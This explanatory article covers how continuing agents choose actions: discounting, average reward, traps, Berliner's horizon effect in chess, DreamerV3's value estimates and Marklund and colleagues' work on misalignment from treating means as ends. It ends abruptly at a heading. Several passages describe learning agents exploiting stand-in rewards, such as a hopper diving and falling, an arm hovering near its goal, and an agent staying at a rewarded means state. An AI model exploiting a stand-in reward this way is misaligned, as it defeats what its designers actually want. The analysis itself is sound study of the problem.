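# How agents with no final state choose actions: stand-in goals and forecasts of consequences

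## What it means for an agent to have no final state

In the theory of sequential decision making, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and is affected by the result, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Many of the best-known problems in the field have an end. A game of chess stops at checkmate, and a trip stops when the car arrives. But a firm that restocks warehouses or a program that manages a portfolio keeps going for as long as it exists, whatever it achieves on a given day. An agent like this is called a continuing agent because its interaction with its environment has no planned end and no reset, meaning that everything is never put back to a starting position.

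An agent with no final state can't choose actions by planning a route to one, so it needs another method. It can pursue a stand-in goal, which is a state or reward that substitutes for what the agent or its designer cares about, or it can forecast the consequences of each action and evaluate them. Both methods can go wrong, and most of the vocabulary for describing how comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that learn by trial and error from numerical feedback.

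### States, actions, rewards and policies

For example, a controller might run a household's heating for twenty years, making one decision an hour. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the temperature indoors and out, the time of day, the oil left in the tank, the wear on the boiler. The actions are the burner settings, such as off, low and high. The reward is a number that measures how good one step is, which here could be a comfort score minus the cost of the oil. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "burner high whenever the house is below 19 degrees and someone is at home".

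Together these make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the problem. The model assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. So if last year's neglect of the boiler affects next week's heating, the state has to include the wear on the boiler.

A reward covers a single step. An agent that burns the last of its oil tonight gets a good reward tonight and bad rewards tomorrow. Choosing well is difficult mostly because an action's immediate reward doesn't reflect its later consequences.

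### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Reinforcement learning divides tasks into episodic and continuing ones. An episodic task consists of separate attempts that each end in a final state, also called a terminal state, after which the environment resets to a starting position. Chess is episodic because each game ends and the next begins with all the pieces back on the board, regardless of how the last one went. Formally, a final state leads only to itself and gives no further reward, so its value is zero whatever the agent does. A planner can work backward from that known value.

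The heating controller has no such number. A house at 21 degrees at seven in the evening is in a good state, but by eight it is losing heat again. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management and content recommendation as real cases in which nobody can reset the environment. They also count some tasks with resets as continuing. For example, a cleaning robot tangled in cables might ask someone to carry it back to its dock. The robot receives a penalty for asking, cleaning resumes afterwards, and the rewards before and after the interruption both matter.

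For a long time, researchers paid little attention to continuing tasks. The workshop paper *Towards Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting* (2021) said that solution methods were poorly understood in both theory and practice, and that there were too few easy test problems. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) observed that most benchmarks were still episodic, and that researchers often cut naturally continuing environments, such as the game Minecraft, into episodes for training.

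The phrase "terminal goal" is confusing here because it has two senses. In reinforcement learning it suggests a terminal state, where the task stops. In philosophy it is an end, something valued for itself, whereas a means is valued only for what it leads to. A continuing agent has no terminal goal in the first sense but may well have one in the second. The family's comfort, for example, can be an end in itself even though no hour of comfort completes the task. A stand-in goal is often a means that an agent or designer has mistaken for an end. Stand-in goals are also called "surrogate goals", but in writing on threats between agents, that term means a goal that an agent adopts on purpose so that threats target it instead of what the agent really values.

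### Three ways to add up rewards

To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards $R_1, R_2, R_3, \dots$. For an episodic task that stops at step $T$, the plain total does the job:

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

Without a last step, an agent's total score can be infinite. A controller that earns 1 point an hour forever has an infinite total, and so does one that earns 2, so comparing totals doesn't show that the second is better.

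The usual repair is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward:

$$G_\gamma = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

This sum is finite as long as the rewards are bounded. A constant reward of 1 gives $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. But discounting can strongly bias the controller toward the near future. Suppose that servicing the boiler loses 20 points now and prevents a loss of 200 points a month later, 720 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the future loss has a weight of 0.0007 and counts for about 0.14 points, so the controller skips the service. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it counts for about 97 points, so the service is well worth doing.

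Average reward, also called gain, removes the bias. It is the reward per step in the long run under a policy $\pi$:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

Wan, Naik and Sutton, in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020), call the average-reward formulation arguably the most important one for artificial intelligence, and stress that it weighs immediate and delayed rewards equally. If the choice about the boiler recurs every month, choosing the service earns 180 more points per 720 hours, so its average reward is higher by a quarter of a point an hour. In a finite problem, though, a policy that is optimal for a discount factor close enough to 1 also has the highest average reward, and how close the factor must be depends on the problem.

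Average reward ignores any finite stretch of good or bad steps. Suppose one controller earns 1 point an hour from the start, while another leaves the house freezing for its first year, at −10 points an hour, and then earns 1 point an hour forever. The second falls behind by 11 points in each of 8,760 hours, or 96,360 points. Divided by $n$ hours, that shortfall goes to zero as $n$ grows, so both controllers have an average reward of exactly 1. This limit is a poor guide when someone has to live through the early period, since the second controller's running average is still −0.1 after ten years and 0.89 after a century.

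In the simplest problems, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its long-run average reward does not depend on where it starts. Many real problems lack this property. In the extreme case, the agent falls into a trap, a state from which no policy can avoid bad states. Elelimy and colleagues argue that a high average reward in such problems may reflect the luck of landing in a region where rewards are high. They would instead judge an agent by how well it acted in the situations it met, compared with specified alternatives.

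### The value of a state

State value says how good it is to be in a state, counting everything expected to follow. With discounting, the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s]$$

and it satisfies a simple consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

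A simple example is a house with only two states, cold and warm. Heating the cold house takes one expensive and uncomfortable hour, with a reward of −4. The house then stays warm, with a reward of 1 each hour. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the warm state has a value of 100, and the cold state has a value of $-4 + 0.99 \times 100 = 95$.

If average reward is the measure, both starting states lead to the same figure, 1 point an hour, and the difference seems to have vanished. Relative value, or differential value, brings it back by adding up how far each reward lies above or below the average:

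$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(R_t - r(\pi)\bigr) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Starting cold gives $-4 - 1 = -5$ in the first hour and zero in every hour after, so cold is worth 5 points less than warm. If the states cycle forever, the sum of these hourly amounts may not converge, and the definition then averages its partial sums. Naik (2020), in slides on average-reward learning, notes that the corresponding Bellman equations have one solution for the reward rate and many for the values. The equations still hold if we add 50 to every state's value, so they determine only the differences between values, which are all an agent needs to choose an action.

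Discounted values split in the same way. Wan and colleagues explain that they consist of a constant shared by all states, $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, and a part that differs from state to state. In the two-state house, the useful part is the 5-point gap between the states. The constant is about 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the values are 100 and 95, and about 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$, where they are 1,000 and 995. Adding 100 points to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises the values to 10,100 and 10,095. An algorithm that estimates values with a relative error of one percent can tell 100 from 95, but not 10,100 from 10,095.

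Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, but only because the rewards never stop. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze, it does best by leaving quickly. With 2 points added to each step, it gains 1 point per step and does best by staying inside forever.

### Working backward and predicting forward

Backward planning starts from a target. The planner marks the states from which one action reaches the target, then the states from which one action reaches those, and so on until it reaches the agent's current state. The agent then follows the marked states to the target. If the target is a real final state, the plan covers everything that matters, because nothing happens afterwards.

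A continuing agent can use this method by setting itself a target. The heating controller might aim for 21 degrees at seven o'clock and work out when to light the burner. The plan is easy to compute and check, but it doesn't cover what happens at eight o'clock or how much oil is left in the tank unless somebody includes those in the target.

An agent can also pass values back from later states to earlier ones without a target. It starts with a guess of zero for every state, then repeatedly recomputes each value from the possible next rewards and next states under the best action. With a discount factor of 0.99, each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by 0.99 or less, so the guesses converge to the correct values from any starting point. This method requires a known model of the environment and sweeps over all its states, which is practical for the two-state house but infeasible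 in most real environments.

A forecasting agent plans forward from the present. For each available action, it predicts the states and rewards that would follow, then picks the action whose predicted consequences it judges best. The number of future steps that the forecast covers is its look-ahead. With three burner settings and a look-ahead of 24 hourly steps, there are about 282 billion sequences of actions, even ignoring uncertainty about the weather. So in practice the agent examines a small sample of sequences or stops early, and estimates the value of the state where the forecast ends. This estimate can strongly affect which action the agent picks. For example, if the look-ahead ends at midnight and oil left in the tank then is given no value, the agent has no reason to save any.

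### Learning without episodes

Both kinds of planning need a model. Many learning algorithms instead estimate values directly from experience, without one. For these algorithms, the lack of episodes is a practical problem as well as a conceptual one.

Wan and colleagues ran four widely used algorithms on simulated robots without ever resetting them. DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn from a stored record of past steps, while PPO learns only from recent experience. The five tasks were to swim, to stand up from lying down, to reach a target with an arm, to push an object into place, and to walk on four legs. The robots could recover from bad positions in all five. The researchers left out Hopper, a one-legged robot that cannot get up after a fall, because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy where a mistake is permanent. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run.

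All four algorithms did reasonably well at pushing. TD3 and SAC learned decent policies for reaching in most runs, DDPG found a decent policy and then collapsed in half its runs, and PPO mostly missed the targets. No algorithm learned a reasonable policy for swimming, standing up or walking in most runs.

To test whether the missing resets were the cause, the researchers added resets at random, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 at each step, and kept the best of the three results. The table gives the percentage by which this increased the final reward rate, where the rate is measured as the gain over a policy that acts at random.

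| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| Standing up | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Reaching | n/a (worse than random without resets) | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| Pushing | 2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Walking | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |

Taking the best of three variants biases the comparison somewhat toward resets, and with ten runs each, the figures of a few percent are weak evidence. The large figures are hard to attribute to either problem.

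Wan and colleagues found two reasons why resets helped the robots learn. In the standing-up task, DDPG's robot stayed near the floor for long periods because it explored too little to learn how to get away, and random resets moved it out of that position. In the swimming task, one of the robot's angles had no upper or lower limit. Under TD3 it drifted to −50 radians within the first million steps, so the algorithm kept receiving unfamiliar values. The researchers rewrote the angle to stay within a single turn, which left the physics unchanged. Performance without resets then rose by 1,608 percent for DDPG, 347 percent for TD3 and 1,027 percent for SAC. This suggests that much of the benefit of resets in that task came from keeping the swimmer in familiar states.

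A further experiment compared agents trained on continuing tasks, where rewards after a reset count, with agents trained on episodic versions, where they do not. The robots returned to a starting position whenever they fell or flipped over, with a penalty of 10 points. On a humanoid running task, SAC trained on the continuing version earned 8.0 points per step and fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while SAC trained on the episodic version earned 6.2 and fell 1.4 times. The penalties for 164 falls came to only 0.16 points per step, and each reset put the robot back on its feet. Falling also did little to raise SAC's reward. Increasing the penalty from 1 point to 100 cut its falls from 215 to about 2, while its reward per step, excluding the penalty, went from 7.64 to 7.61. PPO lost 18 percent of its reward under the higher penalty. Letting the agent decide when to reset helped in a few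 cases, but it made all four algorithms considerably worse on the humanoid task.

The effects calculated for the two-state house also appear in these experiments. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the gain over a random policy by 42 to 75 percent in the humanoid task with resets at falls, although it helped three of the four algorithms in swimming. Adding 100 points to every reward did far more harm, leaving three of the four algorithms below a random policy in the humanoid task. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, known as reward centering, removed the harm from added points and reduced the harm from the larger discount factor. Centering improved SAC by an average of 158 percent across fifteen tasks, with nearly all of the improvement coming from swimming. All the algorithms tested maximize discounted reward, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether algorithms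 built for average reward have the same problems.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) examines SAC alone in more detail, starting with Hopper. The robot in Hopper earns 1 point for every step on which it does not fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. A version of SAC adapted to continuing tasks earned a higher average reward than the episodic version in most runs. Yet its return, the total reward between one reset and the next, stayed below 1,000, roughly what the robot gets for standing still. It had learned to dive forward, fall, return to its feet and dive again, because diving is faster than hopping and a fall does not end a continuing task. The original reward had been a usable stand-in for good hopping only because episodes ended. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant point and subtracted 500 for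 each fall, the continuing version hopped as well as the episodic one.

They then removed the timed resets but kept the resets that follow a fall. Their main test was a two-jointed robot arm that had to touch a goal, which moved elsewhere after each touch. The usual reward was the negative of the distance to the goal. They had to replace it because the arm could score best by hovering beside the goal without ever touching it, so they gave 100 points per touch instead. SAC learned the task when the arm was returned to its starting position every 50 steps. Without these resets, it failed or learned far more slowly in most of ten runs of a million steps, and the arm stood still for long periods or got stuck at the limit of its joint.

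To isolate the cause, Farrahi and Mahmood had the arm follow made-up action values, which are estimates of how good each action is in each state. When they drew new random values at every step, the arm kept finding goals. When they drew random values once and froze them, it found none in the second half of the run. They concluded at first that large differences between the estimated values made the robot overcommit to a few actions. In the proceedings version of the paper, Farrahi and Mahmood (2026) instead point to an action-value function that changes too slowly. In both explanations, the agent comes to favor some states before it has seen enough of the others, and no reset moves it to a different state.

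Two remedies restored the lost performance in simulation. One rescales the signals inside the network that estimates values. The other makes the robot act more randomly whenever its average reward over the last 100 steps has not improved. On a physical robot arm that had to keep a ball up on a screen, the rescaling led to emergency stops, but the added randomness worked, though in a single run.

How much resets matter depends heavily on the task. Without timed resets, SAC still learned five other tasks with rare rewards, though some of them more slowly. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a simulated car that must climb out of a valley and earns a point only at the goal. Occasional random resets sped up learning in a version with extra room for the car to get stuck, across 2,048 repetitions for each reset rate.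 They did not help in the standard valley, where the car reliably finds the goal without them.

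## A pleasant state with no good way out

A reset can free a robot arm stuck at the limit of its joint. An agent that is never reset may reach a state it can't recover from. A small invented problem shows how a stand-in goal can lead an agent into such a state, and how much forecasting the agent needs to avoid it.

### The work-or-indulge problem

Suppose an agent receives 1 point per step for steady work, and it gets a single chance to indulge instead. Indulging gives it 5 points on that step, but it loses 1 point on every later step, whatever it does. If the agent turns the chance down, it keeps working forever.

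An agent that looks for a good state within easy reach and plans a route to it will indulge, because the pleasant state is one step away and gives five times the reward of working. The agent reaches that state as planned, but it then needs a new target, and every state it can still reach gives a reward of −1.

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Planning Horizon*, calls an agent like this an indefinite horizon planner. It looks ahead as many steps as it needs to reach its destination and ignores what it will do after arriving. That is reasonable if the trip is the whole task. The textbook contrasts this with the part of a legged robot that keeps it stable, which can't stop once the robot is stable because the robot could still fall over.

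The pleasant state is a trap, meaning that no policy can avoid bad states from there. If $B$ is the set of bad states, then $s$ is a trap when

$$\max_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the agent never enters } B \mid s) = 0$$

A trap need not be bad itself, and this one has the highest reward of any state in the problem. The definition excludes a state with a 1 percent chance of escape, even though such a state is nearly as dangerous. It also depends on what $B$ contains. If $B$ included every state that is unpleasant for one step, the day before a necessary operation would be a trap. Here $B$ contains the states with a reward of −1, which the agent can never leave.

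*TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, defines traps differently. It considers episodic tasks with a set of goal states, and a trap is a state from which the agent can't reach any of them. This definition doesn't work for a continuing agent, because a task with no goal states would make every state a trap.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

A forecasting agent can compare the two options by adding up the rewards within its look-ahead. Over $H$ steps, working gives $H$ points. Indulging gives 5 points and then loses 1 on each of the remaining $H - 1$ steps, for a total of $6 - H$.

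| Look-ahead | Work | Indulge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | −4 |

The agent indulges with a look-ahead of 1 or 2, is indifferent with 3, and stays out of the trap with 4 or more.

These figures hold only if the agent gets one chance to indulge. If it could indulge at any time, the better plan with a look-ahead of 2 would be to work now and indulge on the next step, for a total of 6 points. After one step of work, it would forecast and postpone again. It would never indulge, but only because waiting one more step would look better in each new forecast, and it would accept if the offer were about to expire.

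A discounting agent can indulge even with a complete and accurate forecast. Working is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and indulging is worth $5 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so indulging is worth more whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.5$, indulging is worth 4 points and working is worth 2. Working still has the higher average reward, at 1 point per step compared with −1 for indulging.

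So far the problem is easy, because the losses start right after the pleasure. Suppose instead that the agent goes on earning 1 point per step for $d$ steps after indulging, just as if it had kept working, and the losses start only then. Over a look-ahead long enough to include some of the losses, indulging now gives

$$5 + d - (H - 1 - d) = 6 + 2d - H$$

Working still gives $H$, so the agent stays out of the trap only if it looks more than $d + 3$ steps ahead. If the losses start after 100 ordinary steps, it has to look at least 104 steps ahead.

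Discounting has a similar limit. Compared with working, indulging gains 4 points now and loses 2 points on every step after the delay. The agent indulges if the discounted losses add up to less than 4:

$$\frac{2\gamma^{d+1}}{1-\gamma} < 4$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent indulges once the delay $d$ reaches 389. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 raises that threshold to 6,211. For any fixed look-ahead or fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough delay will make the agent indulge. Average reward is 1 for working and −1 for indulging, however long the delay is. But average reward is a long-run limit, and an agent can't calculate it from a forecast that ends before the losses begin.

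A longer look-ahead doesn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose an agent that indulges gains 5 points, then loses 1 point per step for five steps, then gains 50 points once, and then loses 1 point per step forever. With a look-ahead of 4, 5 or 6 steps, the agent declines. With a look-ahead of 7 to 28 steps, it indulges, because the forecast includes the 50 points but too few of the losses after them. With a look-ahead of 29 steps or more, it declines again.

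An agent can therefore fall into the trap because it never looked past its goal, because its forecast was too short, or because it gave the later losses too little weight. All of these agents take the same 5 points, so this choice alone doesn't reveal the cause, but changing the size of the losses can. If the losses begin immediately and exceed 3 points per step, an agent with a look-ahead of 2 declines, while an agent that only pursues the pleasant state still indulges. If the losses begin after five ordinary steps, the agent with a look-ahead of 2 indulges however large they are. With the same delay, an agent with a full forecast and a discount factor of 0.5 declines once the losses exceed 127 points per step.

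The remedy depends on the cause. A longer forecast won't help an agent that already predicts the losses correctly but discounts them. Its choice is a mistake only by the standards of someone who cares more about the later steps than it does, such as its designer or, if the agent is a person, that person ten years later.

### The horizon effect in chess

Short forecasts were a serious problem for early chess programs. Chess has a final state, but it is usually too far ahead for a program's search to reach. The program has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached, mostly by counting the pieces. Hans Berliner called the resulting errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and analyzed the effect at length in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

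The simplest case in the thesis is close to the work-or-indulge problem. A program that looks one half-move (one player's move) ahead takes a rook with its queen. The capture looks good because the piece count is then even, but the opponent can take the queen on the next move.

In a more elaborate example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells the example and points out that a person sees immediately that the bishop is lost. A program that looks three half-moves ahead finds that if the bishop simply retreats, a black pawn advances and the bishop falls. So it pushes a pawn of its own to threaten a knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats. The three-half-move search ends there, with the bishop apparently safe and only a pawn lost. On the next turn the program finds that the bishop is still in danger, so it gives up a rook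 for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Berliner called this the negative horizon effect, where a program makes sacrifices to push an unavoidable loss beyond the reach of its search. In the positive horizon effect, a program takes a gain too early because a better version of it lies beyond the search. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. A search of three half-moves favors advancing the pawn immediately, which lets Black give up a knight for it and leaves White with a difficult endgame. If White first spends two moves repositioning a bishop, Black can't stop the pawn or trade the knight for it.

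Another of his examples is a harmless version of the pleasant state. In an endgame with few pieces, the program's scoring rule favors a king in the center, so the program moves its king to the most central square it can. It then has to move again, and since the king is already on its best square, the program looks for the move that lowers the score least. White could have won easily by taking the king around the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns, a plan the scoring rule gave no credit for.

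Looking a little further ahead doesn't solve the problem. One program of the time searched two extra half-moves whenever it found a new best line, which exposed the false rescue of the bishop. But Berliner observed that this extension could catch only threats that took one move to carry out. A better solution, called quiescence search, is to keep searching until the position is quiet, meaning that nothing is about to change its score sharply. In the example with the queen and the rook, this search continues through the recapture and finds the loss.

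A quiescence search works only if it includes the right kinds of moves. Programs of the time typically considered only captures in this phase, but the threat to the bishop was a pawn move that captured nothing. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules in both phases of the search. It considered far fewer moves in each position, so it could search 10 half-moves deep when the best programs reached about 5. It solved many tactical problems but didn't play a good full game, partly because it lacked the knowledge to judge positions. Almost two decades later, Tony Marsland still described the horizon effect as an unresolved defect of chess programs, in a 1992 encyclopedia article that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

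The LessWrong essay *axiological stopsigns*, drafted in 2022 and published in 2026, applies a similar idea to decisions in general. It argues that every forecast has to stop somewhere, because nobody can trace the consequences of even a choice of breakfast to the end of the universe. According to the essay, the best stopping points are situations that are fairly stable and easy to evaluate, and a planner can temporarily treat them as final goals. The essay also warns against always stopping there, and a commenter draws the comparison with quiet positions in chess. This is close to the argument about the pleasant state, but the essay presents stopping at stable points mainly as a useful method and does not work out the case of a trap.

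A trap can be stable. In the version of the work-or-indulge problem with a delay, the rewards stay at 1 point for $d$ steps after the pleasure. A search that continues until the rewards settle down would stop during those steps, having found a gain of 5 points and no loss. If the losses start immediately, the same search reaches them and gets the right answer. Searching until the rewards settle therefore protects an agent only from losses that follow soon after the pleasure.

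### A value estimate at the end of the forecast

The usual repair in reinforcement learning is to stop the forecast after a fixed number of steps and add an estimate of everything that comes later. The agent scores a course of action by

$$\hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} \hat r_H + \gamma^H \hat v(s_H)$$

where $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_H$ are the predicted rewards and $\hat v(s_H)$ is the estimated value of the state in which the forecast ends.

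With correct value estimates, the agent needs to look only one step ahead to solve the original work-or-indulge problem. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the working state has a value of 100 and the state after indulging has a value of −100. Working scores $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, and indulging scores $5 - 0.99 \times 100 = -94$. But correct estimates don't change how the agent discounts future rewards, so it still indulges if the losses start 389 or more steps later.

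The estimate also has to be accurate, and more so the longer the losses are delayed. The agent indulges if it values the state after indulging at more than about 96. If the losses start immediately, it indulges only if its estimate is about 196 points too high. If they start after 300 steps, the correct value is 90.2, so an overestimate of about 6 points is enough to make it indulge.

When the estimate is wrong, the agent is again pursuing a stand-in goal, because it heads for a state whose estimated value doesn't reflect what follows. Planning can make this worse, because an agent that compares many possible end states tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten end states are all worth 90 points, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. There is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case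 the agent will choose a state it has overestimated.

#### DreamerV3

The learning system DreamerV3 relies heavily on such estimates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*, and tested it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its three neural networks are a world model, which predicts the states and rewards that follow from actions, a critic, which estimates the value of each state, and an actor, which chooses actions.

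During training, the system starts from a state in its stored experience and generates a short imagined future. The actor chooses each action, the world model predicts the result, and the critic estimates the value of the last imagined state. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat actions that led to higher scores than the critic estimated, and moves the critic's estimates toward those scores.

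The *Nature* paper gives the prediction horizon as 16. The preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also gives 16 in its text but lists an imagination horizon of 15 among its settings. The two numbers appear to describe the same thing, since the formula for a sequence of 16 imagined states uses 15 predicted rewards and the value of the sixteenth state. DreamerV3 looks ahead this way only during training. When it acts in its environment, the actor picks each action without a forecast.

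The score is slightly more complicated than the formula above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$V_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,\hat v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^\lambda\right)$$

At each imagined step, this mixes the critic's estimate for the next state with the score computed from further ahead. DreamerV3 sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, which for the first imagined state puts about 49 percent of the weight on the forecast that runs the full 15 steps and the rest on shorter forecasts that rely on the critic sooner. The weighted average forecast length is about 11 steps. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on controlling agile drones, describes the mixture as a way to reduce truncation bias, the error that comes from cutting off a forecast.

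The critic accounts for most of the score. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so a constant reward of 1 point per step has a value of 333. The first 15 steps contribute less than 15 points, and the critic estimates the remaining 96 percent. In the work-or-indulge problem, an agent that used only the 15 predicted rewards, without a value estimate, would enter the trap whenever the delay was 12 steps or more. With perfect value estimates, it would avoid the trap for delays of up to 1,701 steps. For delays in between, the choice depends on how accurate the critic is.

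Critics can be good enough to make very short forecasts useful. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The game runs at 20 steps per second, so the system's 15-step forecasts cover three quarters of a second. According to the preprint, all ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by then the system obtained diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes. Intermediate rewards also helped. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 20 minutes away has practically no weight, but the system also earned 1 point for each of eleven items on the way to the diamond, starting with a log. It could earn each point only once per episode, but it had to learn to collect some items several times to reach the next one.

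The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so it is slow to learn about distant losses. If a loss lies 300 steps away and each forecast covers 15, the critic needs at least 20 rounds of updates before its estimate for the first state reflects the loss. The world model also has to predict the loss, which normally requires some experience of it. In Minecraft that experience is easy to get, because the game restarts whenever the player dies or 30 minutes pass, and the system can then use what it learned. A continuing agent that learns about a trap by falling into it has no later chance to use the corrected estimate.

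## An agent that stays at the means and never reaches the end

Even without a trap, an agent can get stuck in a state it could leave at any time, if its rewards give it a little credit for being there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state problem. The stand-in goal is a state that matters only because it leads to the one people care about.

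The paper illustrates the confusion of means with ends through a choice of food. Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. She makes the same choice either way, so an assistant that sees only the choice can't tell whether vegetables are an end for her or a means.

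### Three states and two actions

The three states are a common state, a means and an end. The paper calls the means the "instrumental goal" and the end the "terminal goal", in the philosophical sense. The agent has two actions, move and stay.

| State | Reward | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Goes to the means with a small probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Means | −1 | Goes to the end | Remains |
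| End | M, a large number | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

No action lets the agent stay at the end. If one did, the agent would collect M at every step and the problem would be trivial.

Suppose that ε is 1/98 and M is 200. An agent that always moves spends an average of 98 steps in the common state, then one step at the means and one at the end. This cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 199 points, so the average reward is 1.99 per step. In general, it is

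$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon (M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the means and stays there, losing 1 point per step forever. Even an agent that never left the common state would do better than that, with an average of 0.

Now suppose that the designer gives the means a reward of 10 instead of −1, because getting there is progress. Staying at the means then earns 10 points per step, while a full cycle earns 210 points in 100 steps, or 2.1 per step. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore goes to the means and stays, and its true average reward is −1. The reward at the end is still 20 times the reward at the means, but after collecting it, the agent spends about 98 steps in the common state earning nothing, when it could have earned about 980 points at the means.

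A much smaller credit has the same effect. If the means has a reward of $x$, staying earns $x$ per step and cycling earns $(x+200)/100$, so the agent stays whenever

$$x > \frac{200}{99} \approx 2.02$$

This is about 1 percent of M. Since the correct reward is −1, the designer only has to be wrong by slightly more than 3 points.

Looking further ahead kept the agent out of the trap in the work-or-indulge problem, but here it makes things worse. With a credit of 10, an agent at the means that looks one step ahead moves on, because moving gives 200 points and staying gives 10. If it looks two steps ahead, it can move now for 200 points and then nothing, or stay for one step and then move, for a total of 210. It therefore stays, and it keeps postponing the move, like the agent that could indulge at any time. Longer forecasts have the same result.

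Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 also keeps the agent at the means. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent at the means values cycling at about 234 points and staying at 200, so it moves on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it values cycling at about 410 and staying at 1,000, so it stays. The agent predicts the next states correctly in all these cases, but it judges them by the wrong rewards.

### The degree of conflation

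A designer who rewards the means is treating a state's value as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and define how much of it a reward function contains. A stand-in reward function $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some constants $c > 0$ and $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. Here $V_*$ is the relative value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants allow for reward functions that differ only in scale or by a fixed amount.

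With ε = 1/98 and M = 200, the means is worth 195.02 points more than the common state, and the end 198.01 more. The means has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value, because it is one step from 200 points. Mixing in a small share $\beta$ of value therefore raises its reward quickly, to $-1 + 196.02\beta$ if the common state stays at 0. The agent stays at the means once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.5 percent.

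The paper's main theorem covers this problem for other values of ε and M. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the average stand-in reward has a true average reward of −1. The proof, in Marklund and colleagues' extended version (2025), shows that ε below $\beta/3$ and M above $9/\beta^2$ are sufficient. These bounds are stricter than necessary. With M = 200, they guarantee the result only for degrees above 21 percent, but solving for the exact threshold gives roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$ when ε is small and M is large.

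Whether a slight conflation is enough therefore depends on the values of ε and M. The first four rows of the table below use values from Infanger's slides, also titled *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

| ε | M | Degree of conflation above which the agent stays at the means |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3 | 61% |
| 1/15 | 3 | 43% |
| 1/5 | 20 | 29% |
| 1/15 | 20 | 13% |
| 1/98 | 200 | 1.5% |

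### A picture of long-run frequencies

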